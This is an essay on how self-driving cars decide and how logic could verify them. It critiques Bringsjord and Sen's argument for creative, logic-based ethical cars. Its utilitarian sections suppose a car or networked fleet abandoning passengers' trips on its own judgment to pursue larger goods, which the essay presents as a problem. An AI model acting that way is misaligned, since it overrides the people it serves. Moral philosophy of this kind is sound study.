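# Do self-driving cars need creative and ethical reasoning, and should logic verify it?

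## How a self-driving car decides, and what it means to verify it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle driven by hardware and software, without a human at the wheel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the European Union's approval rules for such vehicles, calls this hardware and software an "automated driving system". The system must be able to perform the whole driving task continuously within stated operating conditions. Some parts of the task happen on a scale of milliseconds, such as steering to stay in lane or braking for a sudden hazard, while others, such as choosing a lane or accepting a gap in traffic, happen on a scale of seconds. The task does not include choosing the destination.

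Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was already giving more than 400,000 rides a week in early 2026, but researchers still disagree about what kind of reasoning self-driving cars need. In 2016 Selmer Bringsjord and Atriya Sen argued that a self-driving car worth building must improvise in situations nobody foresaw and must meet moral obligations, and that only formal logic can make such a car safe. Other researchers give logic a much smaller role, and the companies with driverless cars on the road rely mainly on neural networks trained on data. To judge between these views, we need to know what the car computes from moment to moment and what a proof about the car would show.

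### One decision, from sensor to brake

A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street. A delivery van stopped at the kerb just before a pedestrian crossing hides the near end of the crossing.

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design as a chain of modules, and that chain is still the easiest way to follow a decision. Sensing comes first. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) captures the geometry of the scene, cameras pick up signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. A steel van blocks both the cameras and the lidar, but the car may still find the crossing on a stored map once it has worked out its own position on that map.

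Perception turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a stationary van a certain distance ahead. A child hidden behind the van is not on the list, and the later stages may treat the space behind the van as empty unless the software also marks it as unseen.

Prediction forecasts what everyone nearby will do over the next several seconds. Waymo says it predicts many possible paths for each road user. Here, useful forecasts include the van pulling out and somebody stepping from behind it.

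The planner then chooses the car's next manoeuvre or path. At a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop, a car needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. So the planner has to slow the car before any hazard is visible. The EU regulation requires such "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians and cyclists, including obstructed ones.

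Control, the last stage, converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. If a child does step out, the whole chain has to run again in a fraction of a second. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov used the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car to explain why the system must respond quickly, in the Understanding AI newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

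Engineers used to tune each of these modules by hand and write much of the planning as explicit rules. But as Nebot and Berrio Perez note, the space of possible driving situations is effectively unbounded, so nobody can write a rule for every odd case. By 2026, neural networks do most of the perceiving and predicting, and in the leading systems they also generate the path. Tesla's 2024 software replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network that turns camera input into actuator commands. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model, with distinct parts, that recognises objects, predicts behaviour and proposes trajectories.

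People use "end-to-end" for both designs, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term overloaded. Engineers can train a system as a whole and still keep separate components inside it whose outputs they can inspect. So a learned driver is a driving system whose decisions come mainly from neural networks trained on data, whatever its internal layout.

Explicit rules remain mainly as limits on the neural network's output. Waymo reports that a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and intervenes if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. This kind of software is called a runtime monitor. It checks each decision while the car drives and can block or replace it. Waymo says its monitor is itself partly learned, so it is more than a short list of hand-written rules.

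### Where the car may drive, and what happens when it gets stuck

No current system has to drive everywhere. The manufacturer sets the roads, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive, which together are called its operational design domain. Under the original 2022 text of the EU regulation, the car must recognise, among other things, rain and snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings and the type of road. The United Nations rules for automated driving take the same approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists geographic limits, speed limits, lighting and the other road users the car will meet. A manufacturer can therefore avoid some hard problems by declaring that the car does not drive in snow, but it cannot so easily rule out a van parked in front of a crossing.

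When the car reaches the edge of its domain, or a fault stops it from driving properly, the EU rules require a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the vehicle stable and stopped. The car should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared if it can, and stop in the safest place that traffic and the road allow. Proposed guidance to the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, would let it stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. Regulators therefore require a car only to stop, not to improvise a solution, when it meets a situation it can't handle. However, a car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard to traffic behind it.

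When a self-driving car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it can get help from a remote assistant instead of giving up. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car and the assistant communicate mainly through questions and answers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car starts the exchange and can reject the advice, and about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is too few to supervise every car continuously. The delay also rules out continuous supervision. A message takes a median of 150 milliseconds one way from the American centres and 250 from those abroad, and the assistant then needs time to understand the scene, so they could not brake in time for the child at the crossing.

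How much the cars depend on this help is unknown. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often their assistants intervene, and all seven declined to answer. Its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), also casts doubt on the assurance that a car will ignore bad advice, since federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the vehicle wrong information. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, whereas under the EU text a remote operator "shall not drive". The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that, even when the human only advises, a company can truthfully call its car "in charge" of the driving task while a person performs part of it.

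### One rule, written down and checked

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model or program has a stated property in every case its assumptions allow. It starts with a specification, the exact statement of the property that one wants to prove or monitor. Consider a modest one: *the car never enters a junction while another car is in it.*

Temporal logic is a logic for statements about what holds always, eventually, next, or until something else happens. In it the rule becomes

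G ¬(enter ∧ occupied)

where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". "Enter" is true at the moment when the car crosses the line, and "occupied" is true whenever another car is inside the junction. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, give a similar example: if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. Variants of the logic add deadlines in seconds, or a number for how narrowly the car kept the rule.

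Writing the formula requires choices that the English sentence leaves unstated. The current formula forbids following another car across a wide junction, which human drivers do routinely. A car that never moves also satisfies it, so a designer will want a second rule that a waiting car eventually gets to go.

Deontic logic is a logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. With O for "it is obligatory that", the same rule reads

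occupied → O ¬enter

or: if another car is in the junction, the car ought not to enter. The difference shows when something goes wrong. A car that enters an occupied junction makes the temporal formula false, and there is no more to be got from it. The deontic formula can stay true, because an obligation does not vanish when somebody breaks it, and one can add further formulas about what the car ought to do next or what would excuse it. That matters because good driving sometimes breaks rules. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, mention driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They add that a certifier may need to know why a car broke the speed limit: a wrong belief about the limit is one thing, and speeding as the only way to avoid an accident is another.

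**Testing** runs the real car at real junctions, or on a track, and looks for violations. Suppose the car enters junctions 1,000 times without a violation. If every entry carried the same independent chance *p* of a violation, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 0.3 per cent. The tester can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the violation rate is below about 3 in 1,000 under conditions like those of the test, but not that the car will never commit a violation.

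**Simulation** lets engineers test many more cases, including ones too dangerous to stage. Waymo counts over 20 billion simulated miles, compared with 200 million on the road. But the simulated traffic has to react to the car. If engineers only replay a recording, and their car reaches the junction a second earlier than the original did, the recorded drivers won't respond to it. A clean result shows that no violation occurred in the simulated runs, and it applies to real roads only as far as the simulated drivers and sensors resemble real ones.

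Regulators mostly use these two kinds of evidence. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems. The rules require these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that makers must demonstrate sound design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and road trials, and it does not list formal proof among these methods.

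**Model checking** is an automatic search through all states of a model for a violation of a specification. A simple model might have two cars, each before, in or past a junction, which makes nine states. At each tick of the clock, each car can stay or move one place forward, but our car enters only if the junction was empty when the tick began. The model checker finds a violation in one step, when both cars are waiting at an empty junction and enter on the same tick. A tester might try the junction hundreds of times without seeing this happen.

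The designer can repair the rule by making our car wait until the other has passed. The search then covers the five states that remain reachable and finds no violation, so a violation can never occur in this model. But if the other driver follows the same rule, both cars wait forever and the companion rule fails. Real junctions have more cars, continuous positions and drivers who reverse, and each addition multiplies the states or forces the designer to simplify the model.

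**Theorem proving** replaces the search with deduction. A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions from premises by stated rules of inference, or checks such derivations. Suppose our car decides to go only when the junction is empty and every other car is more than *d* metres from it, and then crosses the line within *t* seconds. Suppose also that no other car exceeds speed *v*, and that *d* is at least *v* × *t*. In *t* seconds another car covers at most *v* × *t* metres, which is less than its distance from the junction, so the junction is still empty when ours enters. If *v* is 20 metres per second and *t* is one second, *d* must be at least 20 metres.

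The argument holds for any number of cars and every speed up to *v*, which no list of runs could cover. Manas and colleagues describe real work of this type, in which researchers formalised several traffic rules in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and verified rules such as keeping a safe distance. Such a proof shows that the car never breaks the specification if the premises are true. The premises don't cover a driver doing 30 metres per second or a car that perception missed. Our car may also meet the specification and still be hit by a car that arrives just after it has entered.

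A runtime monitor would instead use the same formula to check each proposed path while the car is driving. If a path entered an occupied junction, the monitor would replace it with a stop at the line. This would prove nothing in advance about the planner, and the monitor would rely on the same perception system.

All these methods except plain testing need the rule to be written in a form that a machine can use, and nobody has done this for most of the law. Fisher and colleagues judged in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications for checking tools. Researchers have since formalised parts of traffic codes. Manas and colleagues note that this work usually starts with a subset, such as motorway driving or basic intersections.

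### Who wants what from logic

Bringsjord and Sen want the car to work out what it ought to do from moral principles written in logic, with a proof to support the decision. Other researchers translate the highway code into logic and check driving software, or the paths it proposes, against those rules. Advocates of a proven safety envelope leave the choice of maneuver to the planner and prove only that the car keeps enough distance and braking room to avoid causing a crash. For those who think about ethics in terms of risk and legal duty, the moral question is how a car spreads small risks among road users and whether it meets the duty of care that the law already imposes. Companies that build driving systems that learn from data want the public to judge their cars by how their crash rate per mile compares with that of human drivers.

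## The argument that an intelligent car must be creative and therefore needs logic

Bringsjord and Sen (2016), in *On Creative Self-Driving Cars*, address their argument to Daimler, the German carmaker, though they say that any company working on self-driving cars could take its place. They concede at once that Daimler could put such a car on the road without hiring a single logician, but they think this would be a serious mistake. Their reasoning, which they call the Core Argument, runs roughly as follows:

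1. Daimler wants to build an intelligent self-driving car.
2. An intelligent agent is creative, so the car must be creative.
3. A creative agent is autonomous, so the car must be autonomous.
4. The car will also be powerful, meaning that its actions can do great good or great harm.
5. Anyone who builds a car with these four properties ought, out of prudence, to verify its software, be able to see why it acts as it does, have it justify itself in plain language, and make sure that it behaves ethically.
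6. Only computational logicians, who build software that reasons in formal logic, can provide these services, so Daimler must hire them.

### The kind of creativity a car would need

Many readers will doubt step 2, as Bringsjord and Sen expect. Einstein's intelligence may have entailed creativity, but a car doesn't need to revolutionise physics. Bringsjord and Sen therefore look for a kind of creativity that an intelligent car must have, and they reject several candidates along the way.

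One candidate for the creativity an intelligent car needs comes from a test that Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed in 2001. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who objected that computers do only what people program them to do. A machine passes if its own engineers, with full knowledge of its design, cannot work out how it did what it did. This test is too demanding, because Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was "undeniably intelligent" in the authors' view even though its engineers understood it well. Requiring mathematical creativity would also be too demanding. Bringsjord had published a proof that general intelligence entails it, but the proof assumes an agent that has mastered the axioms of arithmetic and the theory about those axioms, and no carmaker needs such an agent. Musical creativity isn't needed either, since Daimler does not plan to have its cars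 compose the music they play.

The paper discusses literary creativity at greater length. If a journey counts as a story, with the car and its passengers as characters, then a navigation system that finds unorthodox routes to JFK airport to avoid a jam, as Bringsjord's did, is already a storyteller of sorts. But this shows only that a car could be creative in this way, not that it has to be. The paper also rejects defending the claim that an intelligent car must be creative by calling all problem-solving creative, since ordinary AI programs solve simple problems and nobody thinks of them as creative.

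Bringsjord and Sen settle on what they call MacGyveresque creativity, after the secret agent in an American television series. It means solving an unforeseen problem on the spot, often by using things in ways their makers never intended. In the first episode, a heavy steel beam blocks MacGyver's way. He cuts the end off a fire hose, knots the hose, runs it under the beam and turns on the water, and the pressure lifts the beam enough for him to swing it aside. They add that machine learning, which they regard as shallow statistics over large amounts of data, by definition cannot achieve such feats.

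To show that intelligence requires this kind of creativity, the authors use a puzzle that the psychologist Glucksberg described in 1968. A lamp, a power source and a switch form a low-voltage circuit with a gap in the wiring. The subject receives a metal screwdriver with a plastic handle and must tighten the terminals on the switch, then light the lamp. The solution is to lay the metal blade across the gap. A robot advertised as intelligent might know that current flows around an unbroken loop, and might tighten the terminals, but then report that it can't work out how to light the lamp. If it failed every puzzle of this kind, the authors think we would have to say that it is not intelligent, even if it used every tool correctly for its intended purpose. An intelligent agent must therefore have some MacGyveresque creativity, though it need not solve every puzzle.

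Their road example comes from Bringsjord's own driving. He had started down a steep, icy street in Troy, New York, when his SUV slid into a snowbank above the kerb. He could neither drive down normally nor reverse to the top, so he used the kerb, the snow and the right front tyre as a brake. About every fifteen feet, all the way down, he steered into the kerb and snowbank until the car stopped, then turned the wheel to the left to get going again.

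### Intelligent in what sense?

When Daimler agrees that it wants an intelligent car, it presumably means one that drives well. The authors themselves imagine the company asking for a car that is "effective, safe, and reliable". But when they deny that the robot is intelligent, they mean that it can't cope with the ordinary surprises of human life. Step 2 may hold for intelligence in this broader sense, but Daimler has agreed only to the narrower one.

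Deep Blue is intelligent in only one of the two senses, since it could not have lit the lamp either. Bringsjord and Sen call it intelligent to show that intelligence does not entail Lovelace's kind of creativity. By the same reasoning, intelligence does not entail MacGyver's kind. They could reply that they mean agents in the ordinary human environment, where everyday problems are varied, while Deep Blue only ever faced a chessboard. That is a fair restriction, but the argument then depends on whether a road, for a car with a limited operational design domain, is more like a household or a chessboard. This is a factual question about how often driving requires invention, so a definition of intelligence cannot settle it.

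The icy hill example doesn't settle whether a car must be creative either. Bringsjord says he probably should not have been driving at all, and a manufacturer could exclude icy roads from the car's domain. If ice formed during a trip, a car built to the European rules described earlier would try to stop safely, and the car in the example is already stopped against a snowbank. Its passenger is stranded but not in much danger. Creativity would have got the passenger home, which is worth something, but a company could reasonably send a tow truck instead.

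Defining creativity by what the designers failed to foresee also creates a difficulty. Bringsjord describes his descent so clearly that an engineer could now program it. A car running that program would get down the hill just as well, but it would no longer be creative under this definition. A carmaker wants the safe descent, and needs creativity only for the problems that remain after engineers have anticipated all they can. How much it needs creativity therefore depends on how many such problems there are and how badly a car does when it simply stops.

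Later researchers treated it as an open question whether machine learning can reach this kind of creativity, rather than ruling it out by definition. *The MacGyver Test* (2017) proposes giving a machine a problem that it cannot solve with its initial knowledge, and observing whether it explores, picks up cues from its surroundings and uses what it has learned. *MacGyver* (2023) tests language models, which learn from large amounts of text, on 1,683 written problems that call for unconventional uses of everyday objects. In response to faulty answers, the paper introduces a prompt that makes the model check whether each step is feasible. A model that solved all these written problems might still be useless on an icy hill with two seconds to act, but it would take experiments to show that learned systems fail at improvisation.

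### From creativity to autonomy

Bringsjord and Sen give three reasons why a creative car must be autonomous. The first is that its designers cannot predict which solutions it will find, though they may understand them afterwards. Bringsjord and Sen count this as a minimal kind of autonomy. By that standard, Deep Blue was also autonomous, since its programmers could not have listed its moves before the match.

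Their next reason is that an autonomous agent could have done otherwise. They argue that a creative solution is not a foregone conclusion, so the car was free to do something else. This confuses what the designers can predict with what the car can do. A program with no random element always gives the same output for the same input. If the car had met the same hill again with identical sensor readings and memory, it would have done exactly the same thing, however much it surprised its designers.

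The last reason tries to measure autonomy without settling what it is. Suppose we record everything the car does as a string of symbols, *s*. The Kolmogorov complexity of *s*, written K(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *s*. The paper defines the car's degree of autonomy at a given moment as the Kolmogorov complexity of its behaviour up to then. Take a very simple record that notes once a second whether the car holds its course (0) or turns (1). A quarter of an hour on an empty motorway gives about 900 zeros, which a very short program can print. A car that keeps finding new solutions produces a less regular string, which needs a longer program, so its degree of autonomy is higher.

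But a car that steered at random would score even higher. Suppose it tosses a coin every second for 1,000 seconds. There are 2^1000 possible records, and fewer than 2^990 programs are shorter than 990 bits. Each program prints at most one record, so fewer than one record in 1,000 has a program that short. The random car will almost certainly score 990 or more, which is close to the highest score any record of this length can get. The measure would rank Bringsjord's descent of the hill, the paper's own example of creative driving, far below this reckless driving, because he kept repeating one manoeuvre and a short loop can print that.

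Bringsjord and Sen mention in a note that the string should also represent the changing environment, but this does not help. Suppose a car runs fixed software with no random element. Anyone who has the software and the complete sensor data can reproduce everything the car did, so the complexity of its behaviour can exceed their combined length by only a small constant. The software stays the same length during the trip, so any large increase in the score must come from the sensor data. The car would seem to become more autonomous because the street is busy. Also, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so an engineer could only estimate the score.

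The case for logic hardly depends on the claim that an intelligent car must be creative. A car that drives without a human is autonomous enough to be dangerous, and engineers cannot list in advance everything a learned driving system might do. If anything, the emphasis on surprise creates a problem for the argument, because it is hard to see how anyone could prove that unforeseeable behaviour is safe.

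### The four services

A car is clearly powerful by the authors' definition, which covers any agent that is often in situations where its actions could produce very large gains or losses. The authors admit that they have not said how large. They also decline to justify the claim that powerful agents need the four services, and instead offer the example of a robot cook that improvises dinners, runs the kitchen without supervision and could burn the house down. Its maker would surely want to verify its software, inspect it, hear its reasons and be certain that it won't do anything unethical.

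The comparison is persuasive mostly because of the risk of fire. A robot that cooked from fixed recipes could also burn the house down, and its maker would have nearly as much reason to verify the software. So the case for careful engineering follows from step 4 alone, and someone who rejects the claims about creativity and autonomy can still accept it.

**Verification.** Bringsjord and Sen point out that a car can pass any number of tests and still misbehave in conditions nobody tested. They are right, and the two cars that enter an empty junction on the same tick of the clock are an example. They add that formal verification is impossible without logic, but this is true by definition and does not show that the whole car needs formal verification. Their version would be expensive because they want carmakers to abandon unverified legacy software and rewrite the operating-system code from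 scratch. They name seL4, an operating-system kernel with published proofs, as the clear front-runner among verified kernels.

**Transparency.** The authors consider a system trained by statistical methods a black box, whereas one built on logic lets an investigator see exactly why the car did what it did. The contrast is less sharp in current designs, because engineers can build a learned driving system from components they can inspect and add explicit checks around it, although this does not explain what happens inside each component.

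**Justification.** The car should be able to explain what it did, is doing and plans to do, in a valid argument that ordinary people can follow. In 2016 the authors thought that only logic-based software could generate such arguments. That claim looks weak now, because language models have since learned to write fluent explanations without any logic of this kind. But a fluent explanation may be unrelated to what made the car brake, so an explanation that a program derives from the steps that produced the decision would still have an advantage in court.

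Under ethical control, a car meets its moral and legal obligations and never does what is forbidden. The authors want this control built into the operating system, where nobody can simply remove it. They argue that only logic can make ethics precise, because philosophers from Socrates to Mill have always stated their theories as propositions and reasoned from them. In their laboratory, a miniature self-driving car knocks another car slightly off course to save a doll of Bert from *Sesame Street*. This causes a small crash, which traffic rules forbid, in order to meet a more important obligation.

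### Could logic have prevented the Google bus collision?

To show why justification matters, Bringsjord and Sen point to a crash that was then in the news. On 14 February 2016, a Google test car was about to turn right off El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the car had moved over to the kerb so that other drivers could pass on its left. Google's engineers had recently taught it to do this because they wanted it to respect "not just the letter of the traffic code but the spirit of the road". Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. It stopped, let some vehicles pass, and then edged back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 miles per hour, where it hit the side of a bus doing 15. Nobody was hurt. Pritchard (2016) reported in *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* that this was apparently the first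 crash that one of the company's cars had caused during testing.

The authors say in a note that the car could have avoided the accident if it had used logics that can represent and reason about the beliefs of nearby human drivers. In support, they cite a general work on such logics by Bringsjord and a colleague. They do not write down the formulas the car would have needed, say which conclusion would have stopped it, or rerun the scene in simulation. They say they "do not press the issue", which seems wise.

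According to Waymo, the car had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The human test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. So the car did have an expectation about the other driver, but it was wrong. A theorem prover that started from the premise "the bus will yield" would have validly concluded that it was safe to pull out. After reviewing the incident and thousands of variations on it in its simulator, Google changed the premise by adjusting the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often.

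On a more charitable reading, these logics could have helped because they can express beliefs about what others will do. Google guessed that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay where it was. A car with the rule "do not pull out unless you have evidence that the bus driver expects you to" might well have waited. But a simpler rule, "do not pull out until the bus has slowed down", would have had the same effect without any reasoning about the driver's beliefs. The first rule would also have required someone to decide how much evidence is enough, since a car that waits for certainty will stay behind the sandbags far too long.

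The complaint about explanation is stronger. Bringsjord and Sen object that the authorities depended entirely on Google's employees to learn what had happened, whereas even a novice human driver could have given a clear account on the spot. They doubt that Google understood the crash straight away. Yet its published account is fairly clear, and Chris Urmson, who then led the project, summed it up for Pritchard in a sentence: "we thought the bus was going to slow down". Still, the explanation came from the company whose car was at least partly at fault, not from the car.

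### A car that does too much good

The fifth reason for hiring logicians concerns the moral theory the car should follow. Act utilitarianism holds that an action is obligatory for an agent if and only if it produces the most overall utility of all the actions open to the agent at that moment. Philosophers have long objected that this asks too much of people, an objection Bringsjord first heard from one of his teachers, Michael Zimmerman. For example, you are reading a magazine and see an advertisement saying a small donation will feed a starving child for a year. As a utilitarian, you can't turn the page without donating. You donate and set off to buy groceries, but outside your door a beggar needs the money more than you need the groceries. Then you remember that the rescue mission around the corner is short of volunteers, and so you never get to do anything you had planned.

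Bringsjord and Sen think that a utilitarian car would behave in the same way. Suppose that taking its passenger to work is worth 5 units of utility. On the way, the car learns that some strangers urgently need a lift, which is worth 50. Since 50 is more than 5, it must leave its route. It may still be able to deliver the passenger late, for a value of 2, which makes the total 52. But if a third party now needs help worth 20, the passenger has to wait again. The car completes the trip only if nothing better turns up before it arrives. If the chance of something better is 5 per cent each minute, a 20-minute trip has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) of being uninterrupted.

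These numbers omit the damage to public trust when a car abandons a trip. People who know that a car may abandon them will stop using it, and then it can do no good for anyone. If each abandoned trip does 60 units of damage to public trust, the detour for the strangers has a value of 50 − 60 = −10, so the utilitarian car takes its passenger to work. A utilitarian can therefore explain why cars should usually keep to their route. But the car would still abandon the trip for a detour worth 500, because the benefit would outweigh the damage to trust.

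The authors expect the problem to get much worse once cars are connected. They picture millions of cars, along with traffic lights, phones and service robots, sharing what they perceive and pursuing plans that no human could follow in real time. They call this the "tentacular" demandingness problem. A network would find more chances to help. If each of 1,000 cars has a 0.1 per cent chance per minute of spotting one, there is about a 63 per cent chance each minute that at least one car will. But the cars would also share the work. Suppose three cars are each on a trip worth 5, and a detour worth 50 needs only one of them. The fleet does best by sending one car and letting the other two continue, for a total of 60 instead of 15, and the passengers in those two cars notice nothing. Connection makes things worse for the average passenger only if the opportunities grow faster than the number of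 cars.

A fleet can do things that no single car could. Suppose an ambulance can get through a jam only if ten cars all give up their trips and leave the road. Getting it through is worth 200 units of utility, and each abandoned trip loses 5. One car acting alone would lose 5 and achieve nothing, so it has no reason to leave the road. The ten together would lose 50 and gain 200, so a utilitarian fleet must clear the way. The passengers' trips would end for the sake of a plan that none of them could see.

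The authors also don't discuss a difference between the car and the magazine reader. Zimmerman's utilitarian gives up her own money and evening, but the car has no plans of its own to give up, so it uses its passenger's time. A passenger who ends up across town could object mainly that the car was generous with her time after agreeing to take her to work, rather than that morality is too demanding.

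### Three ways out

Engineers could limit what the car is allowed to choose. If it can pick lanes, speeds and gaps in traffic but not its destination, the detour worth 50 is not an available action, so act utilitarianism no longer requires it. Bringsjord and Sen anticipate this limit and call it "strangely ad hoc", because it would stop the car from making the world better, which is the purpose of the theory. But the limit isn't arbitrary. The European definition of the driving task already leaves out the choice of destination, and we expect a taxi driver to go where the customer asks. Bringsjord and colleagues later accepted a similar limit in *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018). They still require MacGyveresque creativity of their networked agents, but each agent has a contract and sets itself goals in order to keep to it. In one of their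 examples, a car notices heavy traffic near a shop and learns that a storm is coming. It then recommends a shopping list to its owner for the drive home and leaves the decision to her.

However, limiting the car's actions does not completely remove the problem. If a car lets three others merge in front of it, each of them might gain 4 seconds while its own passenger loses 5. The total gain is 12 seconds against a loss of 5, so a utilitarian car has to let them in, and then the next three. On a busy road its passenger might never get anywhere, even though the car has not left its route.

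Another reply is to give duties to passengers priority. No work from 2025 or 2026 that restates the Core Argument or criticizes it by name has come to light, but recent work in machine ethics bears directly on this reply. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares several simulated rescue vehicles in a simple grid world. In its leading example, the user orders the vehicle to rescue John, and on the way it discovers Sheila. The utilitarian vehicle fetches Sheila first and is then too late to save John. A "dutiful" vehicle makes a detour only if it can still complete its assigned task, so it leaves Sheila, saves John, and then has time to pick up a third victim, Max. Across the experiments, the dutiful vehicle had a high success rate at its assigned task and still rescued others when it could.

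This looks like a small case of the demandingness problem, but it arises partly because the utilitarian vehicle doesn't calculate far enough ahead. Its formula gives 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board. It subtracts 100 for each death and some points for time and exposure to hazards. When the vehicle considers a detour, it calculates the score only up to the moment it picks up the new victim. If reaching Sheila loses 10 points, picking her up adds a net 40, so the vehicle goes. It leaves out the 100 points it will lose when John dies later. A utilitarian vehicle that calculated further ahead might have stayed on course.

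The duty to John also happens to concern a life. A trip to work matters much less, and a car that always put it first would drive past a dying cyclist to arrive on time. So the priority needs exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes rules of the form "when trigger then response", with clauses that replace the response in special circumstances. For our car, the rule might be that when the passenger names a destination, the car drives there, unless somebody on the road ahead is in mortal danger, in which case it stops and calls for help. Only the listed circumstances can interrupt the trip, so the car does not search the whole city for good deeds. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) ranks whole principles instead. When a car with passengers meets a dog in the road, the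 safety of human life ranks first, and this overrides the argument for braking hard.

Deontic logics work well here because they are good at handling rules with exceptions and rankings. But using logic doesn't require excluding learning, although Bringsjord and Sen suppose it does when they reject machine learning as a basis for self-driving cars. The agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) learns its moral reasons, derives obligations from them using explicit rules, and ranks the obligations when it can't meet them all.

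The remaining option is to drop act utilitarianism. Bringsjord and Sen would say that this is unrealistic, because they call it an "empirical fact" that carmakers and the governments that regulate them do choose this theory, or would choose it after reading the paper. They offer no survey, company document or law as evidence. The closest thing to support is that some researchers have used the theory's name. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) analyses the obligations of self-driving cars in a logic called Dominance Act Utilitarianism, which compares actions by the value of their outcomes under each possible choice by other agents. But the designers decide what that value measures, and it need not be everyone's welfare.

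The evidence from makers and regulators mostly counts against this. The European rules give the car specific duties, such as slowing down for pedestrians it can't yet see, and the new UN rules compare it with a competent human driver. Neither standard requires it to maximise the total good. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), a Stanford researcher proposes that automated cars should follow the social contract that already governs human driving. Daimler itself is an awkward example. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) cites an October 2016 *Car and Driver* report, published a month after Bringsjord and Sen's article, with the headline "Self-Driving Mercedes-Benzes Will Prioritize Occupant Safety over Pedestrians". A headline is weak evidence of company policy, but this one suggests that Daimler does not weigh everyone's welfare equally.

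So the demandingness problem is a good reason not to build a car on act utilitarianism, but few people seem to have planned to. Bringsjord would reject it along with every other theory that judges actions only by their consequences. He prefers a hierarchy, inspired by Leibniz and the twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Chisholm, that includes courteous and heroic acts as well as obligatory ones. The 2016 paper leaves the defence of this view "for another day".

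## Moral rules that a theorem prover can apply

Bringsjord and his colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute have spent years writing moral principles in a form that a theorem prover can use. Their most detailed case is the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions that do both good and harm. The doctrine determines only whether an action is permissible, so unlike act utilitarianism it never requires a car to seek out good deeds. It also depends on what the agent intends, so a logic for it has to represent beliefs and intentions as well as traffic.

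### What the logic can express

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) states the doctrine in the team's logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. Every term in the calculus has a sort, or type, such as agent, moment, event or action type. Swerving is an action type, and an action is an event in which a particular agent carries out an action type. A fluent is a condition that can hold at one moment and not at another, such as the car being on the pavement.

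The event calculus is the part that handles change. Holds(*f*, *t*) means that fluent *f* is true at moment *t*, and happens(*e*, *t*) means that event *e* occurs at moment *t*. Other formulas state which events start or end a fluent, and a fluent that has started continues until an event ends it. If an engineer enters the rule that swerving puts the car on the pavement, the prover can work out that a car that swerves at moment 3 is still on the pavement at moment 5, unless it steers back in between.

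The calculus adds operators for states of mind. K(*a*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* knows at moment *t* that φ is true. B, D, I and P work in the same way for believing, desiring, intending and perceiving, and other operators cover communication and common knowledge. The obligation operator also takes a situation, so O(*a*, *t*, σ, ψ) means that at moment *t* agent *a* ought to bring about ψ in situation σ. A car can therefore have an obligation to stay off the pavement in ordinary traffic but not when a child is in the road.

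These operators can't be ordinary predicates. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know this. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" anywhere. We could then conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which is false. The calculus blocks the replacement inside K, B and the other operators.

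Fixed rules connect the operators. An agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true. This is a strong assumption for a car. If a camera mistook a shadow for a child and the engineer entered this as a perception, the prover would conclude that there was a child, so the engineer would have to enter the camera's output as a belief instead. Under another rule, an agent intends to fulfil an obligation if it has that obligation in its present situation and believes both that it is in that situation and that it has the obligation.

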